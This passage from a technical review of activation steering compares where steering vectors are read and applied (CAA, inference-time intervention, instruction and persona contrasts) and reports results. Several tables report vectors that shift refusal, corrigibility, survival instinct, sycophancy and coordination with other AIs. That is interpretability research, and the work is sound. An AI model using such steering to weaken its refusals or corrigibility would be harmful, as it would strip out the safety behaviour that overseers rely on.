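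The letter is the earliest position that could work, because the two copies have identical hidden states at every token before it. At the letter, the difference starts out as the embedding of "A" minus the embedding of "B", which has no information about consent. Attention then adds information from the text of the chosen option. When Panickssery and colleagues let Llama 2 7B continue writing after the letter, it typically justified that answer, so the hidden states at the letter evidently influence the text that follows.

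They also plotted the hidden states along the two directions of greatest variance. The states always separated by letter, and about a third of the way through the layers they began to separate by behaviour as well. For refusal in Llama 2 7B, this happened abruptly at layer 10.

To steer, the researchers add the vector at one layer to every token after the user's prompt. They read the vector from a single answer letter, but few of the reply tokens they add it to are answer letters.

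Panickssery and colleagues built a vector for each of seven behaviours, using 290 to 1,000 pairs per vector, and tested each one on 50 new questions. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13, at vector strengths of −1, 0 and +1. The multiple-choice column gives the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour. For the last column, the model answered without seeing any options, and GPT-4 rated how strongly the reply showed the behaviour on a scale from 0 to 10.

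| Behaviour | Multiple choice (−1 / 0 / +1) | Free text (−1 / 0 / +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.15 / 0.30 / 0.75 | 0.58 / 0.26 / 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.20 / 0.64 / 0.91 | 2.30 / 2.82 / 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 / 0.81 / 0.90 | 2.60 / 3.28 / 3.84 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.40 / 0.75 / 0.73 | 0.20 / 1.65 / 4.38 |
| Survival instinct | 0.27 / 0.34 / 0.62 | 4.28 / 4.75 / 5.66 |
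| Sycophancy | 0.54 / 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.26 / 0.58 / 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.42 / 0.74 / 0.89 | 4.60 / 4.62 / 4.62 |

The CAA vectors for corrigibility, hallucination and survival instinct moved both the choice of letter and free text in the intended direction, and results like these made CAA a standard method. But the refusal vector had a large effect on the choice of letter and almost none on free text, while the sycophancy vector worked only in free text.

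### When the letters cancel

Panickssery and colleagues argue that changing only the answer option isolates the behaviour and cancels everything else. But the two copies also differ in the letter itself. Suppose the behaviour contributes $b$ to each difference and the change from B to A contributes $d$. If the wanted answer is A, the difference is $b + d$. If it is B, the subtraction runs the other way for the letters and gives $b - d$. When A is the wanted answer in a share $p$ of the pairs, the average is

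$$v = p\,(b+d) + (1-p)(b-d) = b + (2p-1)\,d$$

At $p = 0.5$, the letter difference $d$ cancels, leaving only $b$. At $p = 0.7$ the vector contains $0.4d$, and at $p = 1$ all of $d$. Even a small imbalance can matter if the letter difference is large. For example, with $b = (1, 0)$ and $d = (0, 5)$, $p = 0.7$ gives the vector $(1, 2)$, which points more towards the letter than towards the behaviour.

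Assigning the letters by coin toss leaves some imbalance by chance. With $N$ pairs, the factor $2p - 1$ has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N}$, or about 0.06 for 290 pairs. In the example, this would typically leave a letter component of 0.3, compared with a behaviour component of 1. Using every item twice, with the options swapped the second time, makes $p$ exactly 0.5. The only drawback is the extra computation.

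A researcher can also use the formula as a check by averaging the pairs in which A is wanted separately from those in which B is wanted. Half the sum of these two averages is $b$, and half their difference is $d$. If $d$ is much longer than $b$, even a small imbalance between the two groups can distort the extracted direction.

However, $b$ contains everything that correlates with the wanted answer regardless of its letter. If the corrigible option always begins with "Yes", $b$ contains the difference between "Yes" and "No" even when the letters are perfectly balanced.

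### Balanced letters, uneven effects

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) randomly split the training examples equally between those where A was the wanted answer and those where B was. Where the options were "Yes" and "No", they balanced those in the same way. They tested CAA vectors on 40 datasets, most of them about a model's persona or attitudes, using Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. Unlike the original method, they added the vector only at the last token.

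They measured the effect on each item separately. At each of seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, they took the output score (logit) of the wanted letter minus that of the unwanted one, then fitted a straight line to these differences. The slope is the item's steerability. For example, if the differences are −1, 1 and 3 at strengths of −1, 0 and 1, the steerability is 2. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model towards the unwanted answer.

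Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half the items had a negative slope. Part of the variation depended on which letter marked the wanted answer. The corrigibility vector worked better when that letter was B, and a self-awareness vector worked better when it was A. In some datasets, the letter and the choice between "Yes" and "No" explained much of the variation, but in others most of it was unexplained.

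This can happen even when the letters cancel in the vector. Suppose a vector raises the wanted answer's score by 1 because of its meaning, but later layers also turn part of it into a preference of 2 for the letter A. Items with A as the wanted answer then shift by 1 + 2 = 3, and those with B shift by 1 − 2 = −1. The average shift of +1 looks like success, although half the items move the wrong way. Balancing removes the average letter difference at the reading position, but the remaining vector can still favour a letter at the application position.

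Steerability seems to depend more on the dataset than on the model. The rank correlation between Llama's and Qwen's steerability across datasets was 0.77. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts also tended to work when Tan and colleagues added instructions for or against the behaviour, with rank correlations of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen.

### Does the vector follow the old letter or the meaning?

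Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* They built a vector using one set of meanings for the answer letters, then changed what the letters meant and kept the same vector.

Their main data came from NormBank, a collection of social norms in which the same behaviour can be taboo, normal or expected depending on the context. NormBank labels cooking on a boat taboo for the engineer and expected for the chef. Each prompt described a situation, listed the options "A. taboo", "B. normal" and "C. expected", and ended in "Answer:". The researchers read the hidden state at the end of "Answer:", before any answer letter, and subtracted the average for one label from the average for another. They later added the resulting vector once, at the same position.

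The two halves of a pair here differ in the situation, whereas in the original CAA they differ in the answer letter. During extraction, "expected" was always C and "taboo" was always A, so $p = 1$ and the effect of the letters does not cancel out.

Suppose the vector points from taboo to expected, and the letters now mean A = expected, B = taboo and C = normal. Adding the vector should raise A relative to B if it encodes the meaning, or C relative to A if it encodes the old letters. The table shows both effects, averaged over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three pairs of labels. Each number is the change in the difference between two log probabilities, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length. A change of 3 multiplies the odds by about 20.

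| Meaning of A / B / C | Effect on the old letters | Effect on the meaning | Meaning effect if only letters moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (as in extraction) | 4.63 | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 | −1.50 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 | −1.54 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 | 0 |
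| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 | 0 |

The effect on the old letters was larger than the effect on the meaning in all five new assignments. The last column, which is not from the paper, shows the effect on the meaning if each vector raised its old target letter, lowered its old source letter by the same amount and left the third letter alone. In the second row, the vector from taboo to expected would raise C by 1.5 and lower A by 1.5. A now means "expected" and B "taboo", so the effect on the meaning would be −1.5. The measured effects are all higher than predicted, so the vectors probably also acted on the meaning to some extent, though unequal shifts in the three letters could explain part of the gap.

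Gao and colleagues also varied the order of the options and replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. In every model, the vector followed the identifier more than the row it appeared in. The vector also depended partly on the particular letters. In Mistral 7B, the effect fell from 4.68 with A, B and C to 0.97 with X, Y and Z and 0.32 with digits. Qwen2.5 7B was an exception in this larger test because its vectors followed the meaning more than the identifier.

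The result hardly changed when the researchers kept only the pairs that a model classified correctly under all six assignments. This makes it less likely that a vector appeared to follow the old letters just because the model couldn't handle the new assignment. That was a concern because the unsteered models classified only about half of the situations correctly, where chance is a third.

Another experiment split the vector into two parts, using the few directions in the hidden state that most strongly affect the scores of the letters. The part along these directions made up 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of its effect on the old letters. The other part kept 1.0%.

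### What the result implies for reading at the letter

At the end of "Answer:", the model uses the hidden state to predict the next token, which is the letter. If two situations have different correct letters, the difference between their hidden states will therefore include a component that makes one letter more likely. In the original CAA, the letter is already in the prompt and the model is predicting what comes after it, so the letter difference enters through the identity of the current token. Balancing the letters reduces both kinds of contamination.

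Gao and colleagues confirmed this for the pre-answer position. They extracted a vector under each of the six assignments and averaged them. The averaged vector followed the meaning more than the old identifier in three of the four models, and in the fourth, Mistral, the identifier's advantage fell from 1.67 to 0.17. But averaging reduced the effect under the original assignment from 4.62 to 1.26. When the model answered with the words "taboo", "normal" or "expected" instead of letters, the averaged vector had a larger effect than the original one, 3.91 compared with 2.85.

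In the late layer used here, moving the reading position to an earlier token did not help. At the end of the situation's description, before the question and the options, the hidden state can't reflect which letter goes with which option. A vector from there had almost no effect on the old letters (0.004 instead of 0.218, measured in probability), but its effect on the meaning also fell, from 0.017 to 0.007. Lengthening the vector did not help either.

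The researchers took the original CAA vectors for hallucination and refusal and swapped the letters of the two answers in the test questions. The vectors' effect was then 0.94 to 1.10 times its original size. If the vectors had only made one letter more likely, the swap would have reversed the effect. The study therefore does not show that published CAA vectors mainly make one answer letter more likely.

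The layer may also explain part of the difference. Gao and colleagues' main experiments used layers three quarters of the way through each model, while the original CAA used layer 13 of 32 in Llama 2 7B. When they repeated their test halfway through the models, the meaning had a larger effect than the old letters, about 0.13 compared with 0.07. The old letters had the larger effect from 62.5% of the depth onwards.

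This may also help explain their results on other data. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence implies another, the vectors again followed the old letters on average, though not in Qwen. On Social Chemistry 101, which labels actions bad, ok or good, the vectors followed the meaning in all five new assignments. Gao and colleagues present this as a difference between tasks, but they also used an earlier layer for Social Chemistry 101 in three of the four models.

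### From letters to free text

Two later studies also found that the refusal vector failed in free text. Gao and colleagues applied the published vectors to Llama 2 7B and 13B and had three language models rate the replies from 0 to 10. The hallucination vector raised hallucination by 1.60 points, and the sycophancy vector raised sycophancy by 1.11. The refusal vector changed refusal by −0.13, with a 95% interval from −0.54 to 0.18, although it had a large effect on multiple-choice answers. Two people rated 180 of the replies without knowing how the model had been steered, and their ratings agreed closely with the language models' ratings.

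The refusal directions from the end of the prompt were far more effective at causing refusals than those from answer letters, possibly because a letter in a multiple-choice question represents a choice between two descriptions of a reply, whereas the last prompt tokens are where the model prepares to refuse. But CAA doesn't add its vector to the tokens of the user's prompt, while Arditi and colleagues add theirs to every token, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference in effectiveness comes from the reading position.

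Raj (2026) studied the same seven behaviours in *How Far Can You Steer?*, using Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. On a scale from 0 to 4, sycophancy in free text was 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. Refusal fell from 2.62 to 2.25 with negative steering, but positive steering did not raise it (2.51). Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 with both negative and positive steering. The hallucination result differs from those of the other two studies, so a vector that works in one model may not work in another.

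Since the four models' templates and tokenizers differ, Raj keeps each model's own template and matches token positions by role instead of index. Raj reads the hidden state at the token that carries the answer, using the same position for both members of a pair. For multiple-choice tests, the prompt stops where the model must choose an answer. In free text, steering starts where the reply begins and continues at every later token.

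### Strength and lost capability

A stronger vector usually changes behaviour more, but it can also make the model worse at other tasks. Panickssery and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B on MMLU, a broad set of knowledge questions that they reduced to two options each. The average probability of the correct answer was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it, which they describe as no significant effect. But chance is 0.5 with two options, so the drop to 0.57 from subtracting the hallucination vector removed about half of the model's margin over chance.

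Raj sets the acceptable loss of accuracy in advance. For each model and behaviour, he first chooses the layer with the largest behavioural effect. Then he chooses the steering strength that changes behaviour most without lowering accuracy by more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on any of three benchmarks: MMLU, a set of science questions, and a test of commonsense reasoning. He applies the limit to the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. He then fixes the layer and strength and tests them on new questions.

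| Allowed loss | Settings with any steering (of 56) | Settings that also passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

A setting is one combination of model, behaviour and steering direction. To pass, it had to keep both its behavioural effect and the model's accuracy. Under the strictest limit, 23 of the 24 settings kept their behavioural effect, so nearly all the failures concerned accuracy. Some of these failures may reflect uncertainty instead of real damage, because with 1,500 questions the confidence interval for the change in accuracy can extend more than one point below zero even if accuracy has not changed.

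The average behavioural effect on new questions was a change of 0.124 in probability. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, and neither did vectors built from the same pairs with the wanted and unwanted answers swapped at random. The CAA vectors therefore contain information about the behaviour, but steering may still do harm that the three benchmarks miss. With the settings chosen for a 3-point limit, accuracy on 64 grade-school mathematics problems fell by 10 points on average, though the sample is small and only 14 of the 56 settings showed a clear fall. These problems require the model to write out several steps, and CAA adds the vector at each token of those steps.

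### Inference-time intervention

Inference-time intervention (ITI), which Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, also compares contrasting answers, but it reads activations at the last token of each question-answer pair. Each training pair is a question followed by a complete true or false answer.

The method reads individual attention heads instead of the whole hidden state. An attention step has several heads that work in parallel and collect different information from earlier tokens. The model combines their outputs and adds the result to the hidden state. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, with 32 in each of its 32 layers.

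ITI first trains a linear probe on each head's output to predict whether the answer is true. It ranks the heads by the accuracy of their probes on validation data and keeps only the best ones. For each selected head $k$, it then finds a direction $u_k$ from the average output for false answers to the average output for true ones. While the model writes, ITI shifts the output $z_k$ of each selected head at every generated token:

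$$z_k \leftarrow z_k + \alpha u_k$$

The method doesn't directly change any other heads, although the shift may still affect the outputs of those in later layers. Panickssery and colleagues report that the method made answers more truthful on adversarial benchmarks with little loss of fluency, and that it needed relatively little training data.

The selection step needs enough validation data. With 200 balanced examples, a probe that has learned nothing scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The best of 1,024 independent probes like this would score about 61% by chance. A head whose probe scores near 61% may therefore contain no information about truth.

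Accurate probes did not always lead to effective steering with this method either. Gao and colleagues adapted ITI to NormBank, trying 8 to 48 heads and several strengths. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best head's probe predicted the label with 0.785 accuracy, but steering with the selected heads did not make the target answer more likely, even under the original letters. They excluded this model and continued with the other three.

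In those models, the ITI vectors still followed the old letters after reassignment, as the CAA vectors had. Their effect ranged from 6.26 to 7.34 on the old letters and from −3.05 to 1.71 on the meaning, so choosing individual heads did not stop the vectors from following letters instead of meaning. But this version read the last prompt token, before an answer, and again used one fixed assignment of letters. The original ITI reads complete answers without option letters, so we can infer little from this result about its truthfulness directions.

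### A choice between options or a completed statement

Either method can use the question about the capital of South Carolina. For CAA, the researcher writes it as a multiple-choice question with the options "(A) Columbia" and "(B) Charleston" and reads the hidden state at the answer letter. For ITI, the researcher reads the hidden state at the last token of "The capital of South Carolina is Columbia" and of the same sentence with "Charleston".

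The hidden state at the answer letter can contain information about both options and which one the prompt selected. This position suits behaviours that involve choosing one action over another, such as consenting to a change or taking a smaller reward now. These choices are not true or false, so a truth probe can't classify them. Using this position relies on the model connecting the letter with the text of its option, which small models may do poorly.

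At the end of a completed statement, the model has no letter to look up, and the hidden state can reflect whether the whole statement is true. But the two answers differ in many words instead of one letter. If false answers in the training data tend to be longer, more confident or more likely to end in a name, the direction can include these differences. Balancing the wording of hundreds of true and false answers is much harder than balancing two letters. Reading at the exact answer tokens would leave out any text after the answer, but the differences between the answers would remain.

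Their results don't show which position gives the better steering vector. CAA and ITI also differ in whether they change the whole hidden state or selected heads, and Gao and colleagues compare only the pattern of the two methods' effects because the methods used different strengths. A fair comparison would take the same true and false answers, read the whole hidden state at a balanced letter and at the end of the written answer, and add both vectors to the same tokens after scaling them to the same length. It should score free text as well as letters, since those two results can differ a lot, as they did for the refusal vector.

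## Extracting a direction from contrasting instructions

Some concepts are easiest to elicit by asking the model to express them. To get a direction for the fear of marriage, a researcher can put the instruction "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage" in front of some questions, leave it out of others, and compare the hidden states. This works for any concept that can be described in a sentence, and it doesn't require writing contrasting answers. But under causal attention, an instruction at the start of a prompt can change the hidden states of every token after it, so almost all of them are possible reading positions. The researcher can read a template token at the end of the prompt, average over the prompt, or let the model reply and average over the reply.

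### Four template tokens and 512 concepts

Davarmanesh and colleagues measured how much the choice of template token matters in Llama 3.1 8B. They used an existing benchmark of 512 concepts in five classes: fears, places that someone loves, personas such as Albert Einstein, experts in a field, and moods. For each concept, they asked the model for its thoughts on 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make it". Half the prompts began with the instruction for the concept. The two halves used different statements, so differences in their content cancel only on average.

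At each layer, the researchers trained a recursive feature machine (RFM), a nonlinear regression that predicts from the hidden state whether the instruction is present. The concept vector is the direction in which this prediction changes most. They added the vectors to all tokens in every layer except the first, and asked the steered model five questions. GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed the concept. Everything stayed the same except the token from which they read the hidden state:

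| Token read | Fears | Places | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start_header_id (−4) | 74.5% | 76.7% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| assistant (−3) | 9.3% | 6.7% | 24.7% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| end_header_id (−2) | 10.3% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| newline (−1) | 12.1% | 23.3% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7% | 77.9% | 62.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

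The best token depends on the class. Fears scored 74.5% with start_header_id and 10.3% with end_header_id, which comes two tokens later. Moods scored higher with end_header_id (99.0%) than with start_header_id (72.5%). Earlier work on this benchmark had used end_header_id for every class, which made most fears look almost impossible to steer. The newline, from which the model predicts the first word of its reply, was not the best token for any class.

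The reversal does not depend on RFM. With a difference in means, fears scored 72.5% with start_header_id and 5.9% with end_header_id, while moods scored 53.9% and 97.1%. The other three extraction methods gave the same pattern.

Davarmanesh and colleagues describe the percentages as shares of concepts steered successfully, but each is the average share of questions on which the answer showed the concept. For each question, they kept the best result from six steering strengths, so someone who had to fix one strength in advance would probably get lower scores. They did not test the token at −5, which ends the user's message and which the search for a refusal direction had selected in Llama 3.

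The replies they print suggest a possible reason for the reversal. When they steered towards a fear of bacteria with a vector from end_header_id, the reply described shuddering and whimpering about an endless nightmare but did not mention bacteria. When they steered towards an overjoyed mood with a vector from start_header_id, the reply calmly described a sunny beach. The start_header_id token may hold more information about the subject of the instruction, while later tokens may hold more about how the model will reply. This would explain the results for fears, places and moods. It fits the results for experts less well, because an expert also has a subject but end_header_id worked better. The printed replies are also a small selection, meant to show where fixed tokens fail.

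### Choosing the token by attention

The best token could also differ between layers. With four tokens and 32 layers there are $4^{32}$ combinations, far too many to test by steering. Davarmanesh and colleagues therefore choose the token at each layer from the model's attention weights, which determine how much a token draws on each earlier token. The rule has three steps:

1. For every prompt that contains the instruction, add up the attention weights from a candidate token to the tokens of the instruction. All of a token's weights sum to 1, so the result is the share of its attention that goes to the instruction.
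2. Keep the highest share that the candidate reaches on any prompt.
3. Choose the candidate for which this number is highest.

As a formula, with $A_{t,j}^{(l)}(p)$ for the attention weight from token $t$ to token $j$ at layer $l$ in prompt $p$, the chosen token is

$$t_l = \arg\max_{t}\; \max_{p} \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{instruction}} A_{t,j}^{(l)}(p)$$

This version leaves out the separate attention heads.

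Suppose there are only two prompts. The token start_header_id gives 0.30 of its attention to the instruction in one prompt and 0.10 in the other, while end_header_id gives 0.22 and 0.20. The rule selects start_header_id because it has the highest single value, 0.30. Averaging over the prompts would select end_header_id, with 0.21 against 0.20. Under the rule, a single prompt out of 200 can therefore determine the choice. Davarmanesh and colleagues also tried the average, and the overall score fell from 78.2% to 73.1%. The score for places fell from 77.9% to 52.7%, but the score for personas rose from 62.7% to 68.3%.

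The attention rule scored 16.9 points higher than the best fixed token. Much of this gain comes from using different tokens for different classes. Using the best fixed token for each class would give an average of 73.5%. The rule improves on that almost entirely through the experts class, where it scored 78.6% and the best fixed token scored 54.7%. In each of the other four classes, it came within two points of the best fixed token for that class. Changing the token from layer to layer therefore probably helps for experts. The rule is also easier to apply because it needs only the attention weights, while finding the best token for each class takes a full round of steering and judging for every candidate.

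The choice of token mattered more than the choice of extraction method. A difference in means at tokens chosen by attention scored 74.4%, while RFM scored 61.3% at its best fixed token. Linear regression was the only method that still scored much lower than the others with tokens chosen by attention, at 50.8%.

### Whether attention shows that the concept is present

Information about the instruction can reach a template token only through attention, so the rule is plausible. But the attention weight at one layer only roughly measures how much information about the concept has reached the token.

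The attention weight measures how strongly one token attends to another, but not what information it takes from it. A template token might attend mainly to "Personify someone", which is unrelated to marriage. It can also get the concept indirectly, from the tokens of the statement, which have already attended to the instruction. Because the hidden state is a running sum, a concept added in layer 10 can remain in layer 20 even if the token no longer attends to the instruction. High attention to the instruction is therefore a reason to try a token, but tokens with low attention may also work.

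Davarmanesh and colleagues support the rule mainly with its steering results. They also compared it with a simpler rule, which picks the token where the difference between hidden states with and without the instruction has the greatest length. Choosing by attention gave the larger improvement. They suspect that a large difference can have causes other than the concept. For example, the instruction lengthens the prompt, which raises the position number of every later token. Some tokens may also have larger hidden states than others, and the simpler rule would tend to pick them regardless of what they contain. Dividing each difference by the usual variation at that token would make the comparison fairer.

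The complete method of Davarmanesh and colleagues scores 94.8%, but the reading position accounts for only part of this. Changing the labels raises the score from 78.2% to 94.8%. Normally, every prompt with the instruction gets the label 1 and every other prompt gets 0. The complete method replaces the 1 with the share of attention that the chosen token gives to the instruction in that prompt. These soft labels are meant to capture how much the instruction matters in each prompt. For example, an instruction to play someone who is afraid of snakes should matter more when the question is about the person's greatest fear than when it is about the colour of the sky.

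The researchers tried ten steering strengths with soft labels and six with ordinary ones, but ordinary labels still scored only about 78% over the wider range. The complete method can also select which layers to steer, but this does not explain the gain in Llama 3.1 8B either, because steering all layers except the first worked best there.

Soft labels are less reliable in larger models. In Llama 3.1 70B, they lowered the average score from 83.0% to 72.5%. With three times as many prompts, they reached 84.3%, compared with 83.4% for ordinary labels. In Llama 3.3 70B, they helped with both amounts of data. With a difference in means, which has no labels to soften, a researcher could get a similar effect by giving more weight to prompts with more attention to the instruction.

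### The same request with and without an instruction

A tighter contrast uses the same request with and without an instruction. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) paired requests such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with the same request plus an instruction to format the output as JSON. They took the difference between the two hidden states at the last input token, averaged it over many requests, and added the result to all tokens at one layer. They tested this on Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Gemma 2, using instructions that a program can check, such as writing in lowercase or in a particular language.

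The first check was whether Phi-3's hidden state at the last token contains information about the instruction. When the instruction was to answer in Urdu, the hidden states for two different requests that both included it were more similar than those for the same request with and without it. The instruction evidently affected that hidden state more than the subject of the request did. The effect was weaker but still visible when the instruction was to put the answer in quotation marks.

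When the prompt left out the format or language instruction, the models met the requirement by accident about 10% of the time, and steering raised this to about 30%. When the prompt included the instruction, the models already followed it 60% to 90% of the time, and steering noticeably improved two of the four models. Stolfo and colleagues read from the last input token throughout, so their results show that this position can work, but not that it is the best choice.

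Their experiments also show how an instruction's wording affects the vector. To stop a model from using a certain word, they first computed a vector from requests with and without an instruction to avoid that word. Adding the vector made the word more likely, because only the requests with the instruction mentioned the word, so the difference contained the word itself. They solved this by computing a vector for including the word and subtracting it.

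The vectors for languages may have a similar problem. Stolfo and colleagues looked up which output words each vector makes more likely. For German, these were mostly common German words, such as "die" and "im". For Urdu they were "Islam" and "Pakistan", and for Hindi "Indian" and "India", which name topics associated with the language rather than belonging to it. This check is rough because the list depends on the model's vocabulary, but it suggests that an instruction naming a language can also bring in topics associated with that language.

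Averaging over requests can also remove information needed for steering. One instruction was to end the reply with a given sentence, which differed from prompt to prompt. The average could not encode any particular sentence, which probably explains why steering worked less well for this instruction.

### Averaging over the reply

A researcher can also let the model follow the instruction and read the hidden states at the tokens of its answer rather than the prompt. This is the usual method for persona vectors, directions for character traits that Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Persona Matters* (2026) follows their approach, using one system prompt that encourages a trait and another that encourages its opposite. The model answers 20 questions under each prompt. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and only answers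 that score at least 50 on both are kept. The persona vector is the difference between the mean hidden states of the two sets of answers, with each answer first averaged over its tokens.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reads the same tokens for 53 traits, and *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reads them for eight traits associated with crises, with answers of up to 1,000 tokens. *Persona Matters* also computes vectors from the last prompt token and from an average over the prompt, but its reported experiments use only the reply average, so they do not show which position steers best.

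There are good reasons to expect the reply average to work for traits. Filtering the answers removes cases in which the model did not follow the instruction, a problem that Stolfo and colleagues list as a weakness of their vectors. Steering also usually has to take effect in the reply, and a vector averaged over reply tokens, unlike one from a template token, directly describes how those tokens differ between the two kinds of answer. However, this method requires the model to write hundreds of answers and a second model to judge them.

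The researcher must also decide whether to keep the instruction in the prompt when reading hidden states from the answer. If it stays, the answer tokens can attend to it directly, and the vector may encode its wording, as in the example of the forbidden word. If the researcher removes it and runs the model on the question and the finished answer, information about the trait can come only from the answer. A vector from the last prompt token would then be exactly zero, because the two prompts are identical without their instructions.

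The style in which the model wrote remains after the instruction is removed. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors for the same traits from descriptions, dialogues and narrations. In the open models OLMo-3 and Apertus, the cosine similarity between vectors from different types of text was below 0.5. In Apertus 8B, the vectors with the largest average effect on each type of prompt came from the same type of text. On narration prompts, vectors from narration had an average effect of 21.3, compared with 5.3 for vectors from dialogue. Standard deviations across prompts ranged from 17 to 32, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Still, a trait vector seems to capture a good deal about the type of text it came from.

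### A comparison of the mean and the last token

Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, compared the two readings directly, using texts in different languages instead of instructions. They gave Llama 3.1 8B six worked examples in English, followed by a mathematics problem in another language. To bring the examples closer to the problem's language, they added a language vector to the model's hidden states. They computed this vector from parallel texts, each containing six questions with answers, by subtracting the English hidden states from those for the other language.

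With vectors averaged over all tokens, the model solved 65.87% of the problems on average across 12 languages. With vectors from the last token, it solved 59.92%, slightly below the 61.01% it solved without steering. The mean did better in 11 languages and tied in Japanese, where the researchers left the model unsteered because no setting had helped in validation. Each language had only 84 test problems, so a single problem changes the score by 1.2 points and the results for individual languages are rough, but the mean's advantage is very consistent across languages.

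Random vectors of the same length as the mean vectors reached 62.43%, so about 1.4 of the 4.9 points that the mean vectors gained over no steering may have little to do with language. The last-token vectors did worse than the random ones, so on average they pushed the model in an unhelpful direction rather than just having a weak effect.

Kirtane and Huang argue that information about language is spread over the whole text, while the last token is sensitive to its position and to punctuation. The format of their data suggests another reason for the mean's advantage. Only the questions were in the other language. The reasoning and the final answer were in English on both sides, so the last token was the same and came after the same English sentences. It may have contained little information about the other language. In a text written entirely in Swahili, the last token would be more likely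 to contain this information, and the mean's advantage might then be smaller.

The averaged vectors contained information about the languages themselves. When Kirtane and Huang computed them from a collection of parallel sentences, the most similar pair was Hindi and Urdu, followed by Catalan and Galician. Hindi and Urdu are closely related but use different scripts, so the vectors contain more than information about script. The type of text also mattered for steering. Vectors from these general sentences raised accuracy on the mathematics problems only to 62.00%, and they lowered accuracy from 61.38% to 58.88% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

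### When an average helps, and what else it contains

Averaging works well for properties present in nearly every token. Every word of a German reply is German, so the language adds something similar to each hidden state. This shared part remains in the average, while the parts specific to individual words largely cancel. The same goes for a formal tone or a consistent mood. As with probes, averaging dilutes a property that appears in only a few tokens, such as a polite closing sentence, so it is better to read only those tokens.

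Averaging keeps every consistent difference between the two sides. Replies written as someone who is afraid of marriage will often mention weddings and divorce, so their average also points towards these topics. Using opposite instructions can remove some of this. If the other replies are written as someone who looks forward to marriage, both sets are about weddings, and the difference is closer to fear alone. However, the direction then runs from eagerness to fear rather than from a neutral reply to a fearful one.

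Reply length can affect the average in two ways. If the researcher pools the tokens of all replies, a reply of 450 tokens has nine times the influence of one with 50. Averaging within each reply first gives them equal influence. Even then, a short reply's average covers only opening sentences, while a long reply's also covers later ones. If one instruction leads to shorter replies, the vector will partly reflect how openings differ from later text. Cutting all replies to the same number of tokens avoids this.

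The language vectors show a less obvious effect of length. Suppose the English question takes up a share $s_E$ of the tokens in an example and the Bengali question a larger share $s_B$, because the tokenizer splits Bengali into more pieces. Let $Q_E$ and $Q_B$ be the average hidden states of the two questions, and $R$ that of the English reasoning, which for simplicity is the same in both versions. The difference between the two averages is then

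$$v = s_E\,(Q_B - Q_E) + (s_B - s_E)\,(Q_B - R)$$

The first part is the change of language. The second is the difference between a question and a piece of reasoning, and it appears only because the shares differ. With shares of 0.3 and 0.5, the two parts have weights of 0.3 and 0.2, so the second can be a substantial part of the vector. Averaging over only the question tokens in both versions removes the second part.

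Matching the texts beforehand reduces all of these problems. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 pairs of sentences for each of five personality traits, matches the sentences in each pair for length, topic and grammatical structure, and reads the last token. The same pairs would also work for averaging over tokens. Replies that a model writes freely are harder to match, but a researcher can still check which words the finished vector makes more likely. If a vector for the fear of marriage mostly makes "wedding" and "bride" more likely, it probably represents marriage more than fear.

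## Choosing the tokens to which a steering vector is added

Activation Addition (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), one of the earliest ways to steer a language model with a vector, directly changed hidden states only at the beginning of the prompt. The method ran the model on two short contrasting texts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one text's hidden states from the other's at each position, and added the differences at the matching positions of the user's prompt, starting from the front. When the two texts differed in one token, the method directly changed the hidden state at only one prompt token, and that change could affect the reply only through attention.

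Later methods moved the intervention towards the reply. CAA adds its vector to every token after the user's prompt, and inference-time intervention shifts the outputs of its selected heads at every generated token. Several papers from 2026 return to changing fewer tokens, mainly because adding a vector everywhere can damage the text.

### How a change at one token reaches the reply

An attention step computes three vectors from each hidden state: a query, a key and a value. A token with the query $q$ receives a weighted average of the values $v_j$ of the tokens it can attend to:

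$$o(q) = \frac{\sum_j a_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j}, \qquad a_j = \exp\left(\frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $k_j$ is the key of token $j$ and $d$ is its number of entries. A token's key determines how much attention the token gets, and its value determines what the token contributes. The model computes the prompt's keys and values once and keeps them in memory while it writes the reply.

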